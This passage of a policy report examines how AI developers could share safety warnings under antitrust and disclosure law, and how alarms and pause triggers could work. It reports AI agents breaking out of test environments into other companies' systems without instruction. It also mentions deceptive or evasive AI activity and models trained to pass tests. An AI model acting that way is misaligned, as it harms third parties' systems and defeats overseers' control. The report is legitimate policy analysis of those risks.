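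The Act was still due to expire on that date when Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) appeared on 23 November. As of 5 December, there is no sign that Congress has renewed it. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend it for ten years, but Starks reports that the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will not support a long renewal without a ban on officials pressing social media companies to remove posts. Democrats won both chambers in November (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*), so Paul will lose the chair in January, but that is after the December deadline. If the Act expires, information that companies have already shared under it will stay protected.

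### Does uncertainty stop safety work?

Felstead argues that companies may avoid useful safety work even if a court would probably approve it. A company must pay for a legal review and may have to defend a lawsuit, while much of the benefit goes to others. Just Security adds that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers directly contact their counterparts at other firms. It quotes testimony by Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, who said members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

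Three American companies were already sharing information about distillation through the Forum, so Just Security's article goes too far when it says that American companies are not collaborating against it. The article's authors also have an interest in the matter, because they drafted an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the July bill's sponsors and supports the bill.

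Sceptics can answer that genuine safety exchanges face little legal risk. Felstead concedes that courts would probably uphold most forms of safety collaboration and that investigations are too expensive for the agencies to open casually. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results. Companies may also blame antitrust law when they would rather keep information secret.

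The lapses of the 2015 Act provide a rough test of how much its protections matter. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warns that without them companies might share less and the market for some security services might collapse. Daniel, however, has not seen much change in sharing since the long-term law expired, although the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. But the gaps were short, and companies could expect Congress to close them. AI developers are also more like those new organisations than like banks that have shared indicators since 1999, so uncertainty may deter them more than it deters established ISAC members.

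Another objection is that an exemption would shelter collusion by the largest firms. They could call a delay a safety measure when its real purpose was to keep prices high or hinder a smaller competitor. This objection is hard to dismiss because what some safety researchers want most is an agreement among developers to hold back models. Felstead, for example, examines a proposal by Alaga and Schuett for several developers to pause work after one model fails a test for dangerous abilities.

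| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Companies sign a contract to pause | Considerable, and courts may find it illegal per se |
| A shared auditor tells companies when to pause | Still a concern, but with a better argument for the rule of reason |
| The law requires a pause | None |

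The legal risk depends heavily on what companies do with a warning. A company runs very little risk by telling its rivals to check whether their test environments can reach the internet. The risk becomes serious if the companies agree to delay their next models until everyone has checked.

### The Senate bill of July 2026

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July to exempt both kinds of cooperation. Two members of the House, one from each party, joined them. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would apply to six kinds of risk:

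- theft, distillation or military use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that significantly threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
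- unauthorised access that creates one of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries

The bill covers misbehaviour by a company's own model. The fourth risk includes deceptive or evasive activity by an AI system, and the definition applies during training and testing as well as after release. A system only needs the potential to cause the harm, so companies could discuss a near miss. OpenAI could probably have relied on this exemption in May to tell its rivals that its agents had reached the internet. A lesser fault, such as an agent sending an unauthorised email, may not reduce human control "substantially" enough to qualify.

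The table compares the two antitrust exemptions, using examples from earlier sections. Some answers are uncertain because no court has interpreted the bill.

| Warning sign | 2015 Act | July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious address or stolen API key | Covered | Only if linked to a listed risk |
| Jailbreak that gets help with a biological weapon | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Distillation by a Chinese developer | Doubtful | Covered if the threat to national security is significant |
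| Unreleased model that can plan a biological attack | Not covered | Covered |
| Agent that escapes its developer's control | Covers technical details of any intrusion | Covered |
| Fake dating apps that use several AI providers | Mostly not covered | Not covered |

Companies would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk, though an insubstantial part of the action could serve another purpose. If sued, the companies would have to prove this. A recipient would also need internal controls to limit other uses of the information. Before agreeing to delay or restrict a model, companies would have to tell the Justice Department about the risk and the planned restriction, but they would not need its permission. The department could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their purpose or if the agreement was likely to increase the risks overall.

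The bill would protect information exchange, but not price-fixing, market division, boycotts or exchanges of prices and costs. Unlike the 2015 Act, it does not rule out sharing customer lists or future competitive plans. Companies would need to share such information to compare suspicious accounts or discuss a delayed release, but allowing this would also make abuse easier. Companies could be especially tempted to abuse the distillation provisions, where the security and commercial purposes are hard to separate.

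As of early December, neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill. It will expire when this Congress ends in early January unless lawmakers pass it first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

### European competition law

EU law also prohibits agreements and coordinated behaviour that restrict competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat exchanges of future prices or production plans as especially serious, and exchanges of old and aggregated figures as less concerning. A single meeting can break the law. If a company receives a rival's plans and stays in the market, the authorities can presume it used them unless it objected or reported the contact.

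Under European law, companies can defend an exchange that restricts competition if they prove that it produces real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. An American exemption would not bind the Commission, so the Forum's members would still have to consider European law before exchanging anything about future releases.

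### After an admission

Neither the 2015 Act nor the Senate bill would do much to protect a company that admits its agents broke into someone else's systems. The Act limits how regulators use certain information that companies give the government, but it protects only lawful activities. The bill deals only with antitrust law. If OpenAI had warned Anthropic privately, a regulator investigating OpenAI could still have demanded a copy of the message.

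In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It was looking into possible breaches of consumer protection law, and reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly before the end of the month.

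OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly admitted to their agents' break-ins. OpenAI's case is weak evidence that regulators penalise candour, because Hugging Face already had the name of OpenAI's server, so silence would probably not have protected OpenAI for long. Anthropic's case is more worrying, because its incidents might never have been discovered if it had not searched its own records. Another developer could conclude that it is safer not to search. But the FTC's demands also cover other matters and have gone to people at other companies, so they don't show that Anthropic is worse off for disclosing the incidents.

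Regulators still have good reasons to investigate. A company should not be able to escape responsibility for carelessness by announcing it first, and victims need to know what happened to their data. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, made a related argument to the House Oversight Committee on 2 December. Chilson said the incidents resulted from human decisions about test environments, credentials and supervision, and that the law can require companies to make those decisions with reasonable care. Chilson wanted the FTC and other agencies to enforce existing law more aggressively. Democrats on the committee promised investigations and new rules when they take control of the House in January.

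Criminal law may become a bigger deterrent to sharing. The main American hacking statute requires intent, and in many of the reported cases nobody had told the agent to break in. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested changing the statute to make developers criminally liable for what their agents do. Under such a law, a company's lawyers would have a strong reason to stop its engineers from telling outsiders about an agent's escape.

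Under the Justice Department's leniency policy, the first member of a cartel to confess and cooperate can avoid prosecution, but it must still try to compensate its victims. An AI regulator could similarly reduce penalties for a developer that finds an incident in its own records, tells the victims and promptly warns its rivals. A developer that waited for an outsider to discover the incident would get no reduction.

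## How much detail can be removed, and who must act on the alarm?

Leaving a company's name off a warning may not hide who sent it, and recipients need some of the details that identify the company.

### One report, stripped in stages

Suppose six companies belong to a hub. One of them, an invented company named Larkspur, sends this warning: "On 9 March, Larkspur's unreleased model Heron 5 scored 71% on the Protocol Repair Test. Human specialists average 55%." In the test, also invented, a model must correct mistakes in laboratory procedures for work with dangerous viruses. The hub can remove the details one at a time before passing the warning to the other five members.

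| Latest detail removed | Who could still identify Larkspur | What a recipient could still do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | Call Larkspur, ask how it ran the test, and repeat it |
| Company | Larkspur's partners and outside testers, and everyone else once Heron 5 goes on sale | Repeat the test, but ask questions only through the hub |
| Model | Rivals who know which companies were testing a new model in March | Repeat the test on its own models and compare scores |
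| Date | Anyone who knows which companies use this test | Repeat the test, without knowing whether the warning is new |
| Test | Anyone who later sees the same scores in Larkspur's published results | Run its own biology tests and hope that they measure the same ability |
| Scores | Nobody for certain, but each recipient has only five candidates | Little more than stay alert |

By the end, the warning says only that an unreleased model has a worrying ability in biology, which most members probably assumed already.

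Recipients lose the most when the hub removes the test's name, because they can no longer check their own models for the same ability. Larkspur's name matters much less to them, as long as the hub can forward their questions. A sensible hub would therefore keep the test's name and remove other details first. It could drop the company and the model, change "9 March" to "this spring", and replace the scores with "above the specialist average". Larkspur would be fairly safe from being identified if all six companies used that test, but not if only two did. A vaguer date also makes it harder to notice that a second warning, perhaps from a government agency, concerns the same result.

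### Why six companies give so little cover

A yes-or-no fact that fits half the candidates rules out the other half. It takes about 19 such facts to single out one pilot among 500,000, but only two or three to single out one company among five. Adding members would make a company only slightly harder to identify. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code for AI developers, assumed that the law's strictest duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and four such facts are enough to single out one company among 15.

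AI developers also publish many of the facts needed to work out which company a warning concerns. If a warning in March is about an unreleased model and only one company launches a model in April, its rivals can probably guess that the warning was about that model. The hub could wait to share the warning until several companies had released models, but by then customers might already be using the dangerous one.

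A few details can be enough to identify a person. An older study by Sweeney found that postcode, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Identifying people from their ordinary writing used to take a skilled investigator hours. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI agents could do it instead. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent to find the person on the web. The agent correctly named 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. These users had not tried to hide their identities, so the agent would probably do worse with users who had.

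Anthropic published interviews with scientists after removing some identifying details, and both Li and Lermen's group also tried to identify the scientists. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available tools to link six of 24 interviews to specific scientific works. Lermen and colleagues believe their agent correctly named nine of 33 scientists, though they could check the matches only by hand.

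A Swiss study is closer to the hub's problem because its researchers identified companies. According to Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements*, researchers at the University of Zurich collected more than 120,000 court decisions and compared them with other official records. In less than an hour, they identified the drug companies and medicines in 84% of the anonymised judgments.

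All these searches relied on finding a match in public sources. A warning about an unreleased model may have no public match at first, but it gains one when the developer announces the model and publishes its test results. The hub should therefore assume that an anonymous warning may become identifiable within months. A form with fixed answers can reduce this risk, since free text contains more clues, but it leaves contributors no room to mention something the form's designers had not expected.

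### Recovering the missing detail

Larkspur could give its name to a trusted intermediary, who would question its staff and pass on the answers. NASA's analysts do this with pilots. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out a similar arrangement for the company's public risk reports. Outside reviewers see a nearly complete version and can ask follow-up questions. They then publish their opinion on whether the company had good reason to withhold the missing material, and say whether that material affects their disagreements with the company. The policy requires such a review only when a report covers extremely capable models and leaves out important information. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, which is too long for an alarm.

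Staged disclosure starts with a bare notice to every member. A company then gets the test if it names a responsible person and accepts limits on how it uses the information. It learns Larkspur's name only if Larkspur agrees. Software companies already follow a staged process when they warn each other about security flaws. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes adapting that practice to AI. A clearinghouse would give developers, US agencies and other companies early notice of capabilities that could help either attackers or defenders. However, a company that asks for the next stage may reveal that it has seen something similar in its own model.

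Members could also agree in advance on the questions that a contributor must answer, for example within two days:

- Did the model have internet access or other tools?
- Were its safeguards on?
- Is anyone already using it?
- Has an outside tester repeated the result?

Larkspur would then know before reporting how much it might have to reveal. But fixed questions can leave out the one that matters. Each answer also narrows the set of candidates, much as a total can reveal one member's count even when it is computed secretly.

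Combining an intermediary with an agreed list of questions seems best for an urgent warning, because the intermediary can withhold any answer that would identify Larkspur. The contributor must also have kept the evidence. The European Commission's chapter warns that companies may have lost or overwritten relevant records before they learn of a serious incident.

### How many flags should raise an alarm

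The hub also has to decide how much evidence justifies an alarm. Suppose that each of the six companies raises a false flag in 5% of months without a real danger, and catches a real danger 40% of the time. If their errors are independent and any one flag raises an alarm, the chances are:

false alarm = 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%

real danger caught = 1 − 0.6⁶ = 95%

If the hub waits for two flags, it also ignores months with exactly one flag, which make up 23% of danger-free months (6 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵) and 19% of dangerous ones (6 × 0.4 × 0.6⁵). The last column of the table assumes a real danger arises in one month out of 50.

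| Flags required | False alarms in danger-free months | Real dangers caught | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 95% | 7% |
| 2 | 3% | 77% | 32% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 46% | 81% |

A hub that acts on one flag would raise about three false alarms a year. Waiting for a second flag would reduce this to about one every two and a half years, but the hub would then miss nearly a quarter of real dangers.

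A single flag can even be slightly reassuring if the other five companies stay silent. The flag is eight times as likely in a dangerous month as in a safe one, but each silence is more likely in a safe one. Together, the flag and the five silences have a likelihood ratio of 8 × (0.6 ÷ 0.95)⁵, or about 0.8, so danger is slightly less likely than it seemed before the companies reported.

This works only if all six companies could have seen the danger. They might all encounter the same attacker or the same jailbreak, but only Larkspur can test Heron 5 before its release, so its rivals' silence is not evidence that the model is safe. A hub that required two flags would ignore Larkspur's warning, just as threshold escrow would keep it locked. A company's warning about its own model should therefore not need a second flag.

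The calculation also depends heavily on the companies' errors being independent. If all six companies used the same test and always got the same result, requiring two flags would give false alarms in 5% of danger-free months and catch only 40% of real dangers. Both figures are worse than those in the table.

Shared rumours can do similar damage. If they lead all six companies to raise false flags in the same 2% of danger-free months, a hub that requires all six flags will still raise a false alarm about once every four years. If the companies' errors were independent, it would raise one about once in five million years.

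The hub can privately record which test each company ran and where it first heard of the danger, but leave both out of the warnings it sends.

### What happens when most alarms are false

If 93% of alarms are false, as in the first row of the table, recipients may stop taking them seriously. The best evidence on this comes from hospitals, where software warns staff about risky prescriptions but lets them override the warnings.

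Topaz, Seger and colleagues studied 342,338 opioid allergy warnings at two large Boston hospitals between 2004 and 2013 (*High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, 2015). The share of warnings that staff overrode rose over the decade and reached 89.7% in 2013. Many of the warnings concerned reactions that were not true allergies, such as an upset stomach.

Researchers call this declining response alert fatigue. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, too many warnings of one type can also make doctors less responsive to other types. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per patient admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, which left about four per admission that mattered. The centre withdrew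 the system and redesigned it to send 75% fewer alerts, and staff accepted it more readily.

Doctors may be right to override an alert, so a high override rate doesn't prove that anyone suffered harm. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies in which override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. Experts judged anywhere from 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate, so the warnings that doctors ignored were useless in some hospitals but useful in others.

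An AI company would receive far fewer alarms from a hub than a doctor receives from prescribing software. But its security staff also deal with internal alerts, and OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop the test after the alert of 27 June 2026. Each alarm from the hub would also take more work to check, so companies might tolerate only a few false ones. To limit the harm from false alarms, the hub could tell members how often past alarms had proved correct and drop any test that kept producing false flags.

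### Who has to respond

Recipients of a NASA alert or an ISAC bulletin have no duty to act on it, and nobody was obliged to act on the FAA's evidence before the Washington collision.

Governments have the same problem with AI. A policy memo on the Federation of American Scientists' website finds that nobody is clearly responsible for responding to particular AI-powered threats. *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, from IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, recommends that Congress name an agency to lead the response to each kind of threat. It also recommends making the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, the clearinghouse for reports. Companies may not want to confide in an office that polices their exports, but the government could choose a different clearinghouse and still name the lead agencies in advance. If Larkspur's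 warning arrived, a health agency would then know it was responsible for preparing for misuse of the model.

A duty to investigate would require more of the companies. Each recipient would have to check its own models by a deadline and report what it found. It could decide to do nothing, but it would have to explain why. Under American transport law, the secretary of transportation similarly has 90 days to accept or refuse a recommendation from the NTSB and must give reasons for a refusal. AI companies would need a much shorter deadline. They could send empty answers, so someone at the hub would have to read the answers and challenge weak ones.

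An automatic trigger goes furthest, because it fixes the response before anyone knows whose model is involved. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer stops work on it and similar models, and other developers do the same with their similar models once they hear of the failure. All of them resume only after someone has analysed the problem and the models meet a safety standard. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", though the experts did not have to say what counts as sufficient.

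Under this proposal, a single flag triggers a pause. If each of six companies falsely failed its test in 5% of months, the industry would have about three needless pauses a year. Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold so that pauses are rare. If that threshold reduced false failures to 0.5% of months, there would be about one needless pause every three years, but it would also miss more real dangers.

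### Do automatic triggers discourage reporting?

Anthropic set its own trigger in 2023, when its first safety policy committed it to pause if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of capability before the required safeguards were ready. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of the policy, describes in *responsible scaling policy v3* "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, because admitting them could have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but the same pressure at a less careful company could easily stop a warning from being written.

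Karnofsky adds that the evidence may stay ambiguous for a long time. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk of its model helping with weapons was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A trigger that required such evidence would not have fired during that time. One that required proof of safety would have stopped work for months, even though the danger might not exist.

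Williams and Freund accept much of this argument in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and prefer honesty to a promise the company would not keep. They still think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a more convincing warning to everyone else than a published report. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *responsible scaling policy v3* objects that a company has not really committed to a trigger if it can change the rule whenever it likes.

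The main reply to Karnofsky's objection is that the pressure arises because the same company judges the evidence and bears the consequences. In the pausing scheme that Alaga and Schuett find most promising, a single outside auditor tests every company's models and decides when they must all pause. A developer can't avoid a pause by withholding its results, and pausing doesn't put it behind the others. It could still train its model to pass the tests, so Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping some questions secret. They also worry that a leading company might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals. An agreement to pause also carries antitrust risk, though using an auditor may reduce it.

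A milder trigger would avoid much of the pressure. One flag could automatically start an independent test, and only a confirmed result would lead to a pause. By reporting, Larkspur would then risk a few weeks of scrutiny rather than an immediate halt. With three false alarms a year, the industry could investigate every one, but stopping work each time would be too disruptive.

A hub would also affect the triggers that remain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps commitments that depend on what competitors do. As Version 3.0 set them out, Anthropic will delay its most capable models if necessary to match its competitors' safety, but only if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained catastrophic risks. The company admits that it will often lack the information to judge this. A hub could provide that information,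 but if it warned that one competitor had lost control of a model, the condition would no longer hold, and Anthropic could be released from its duty to wait unless the hub's own rules required a response.
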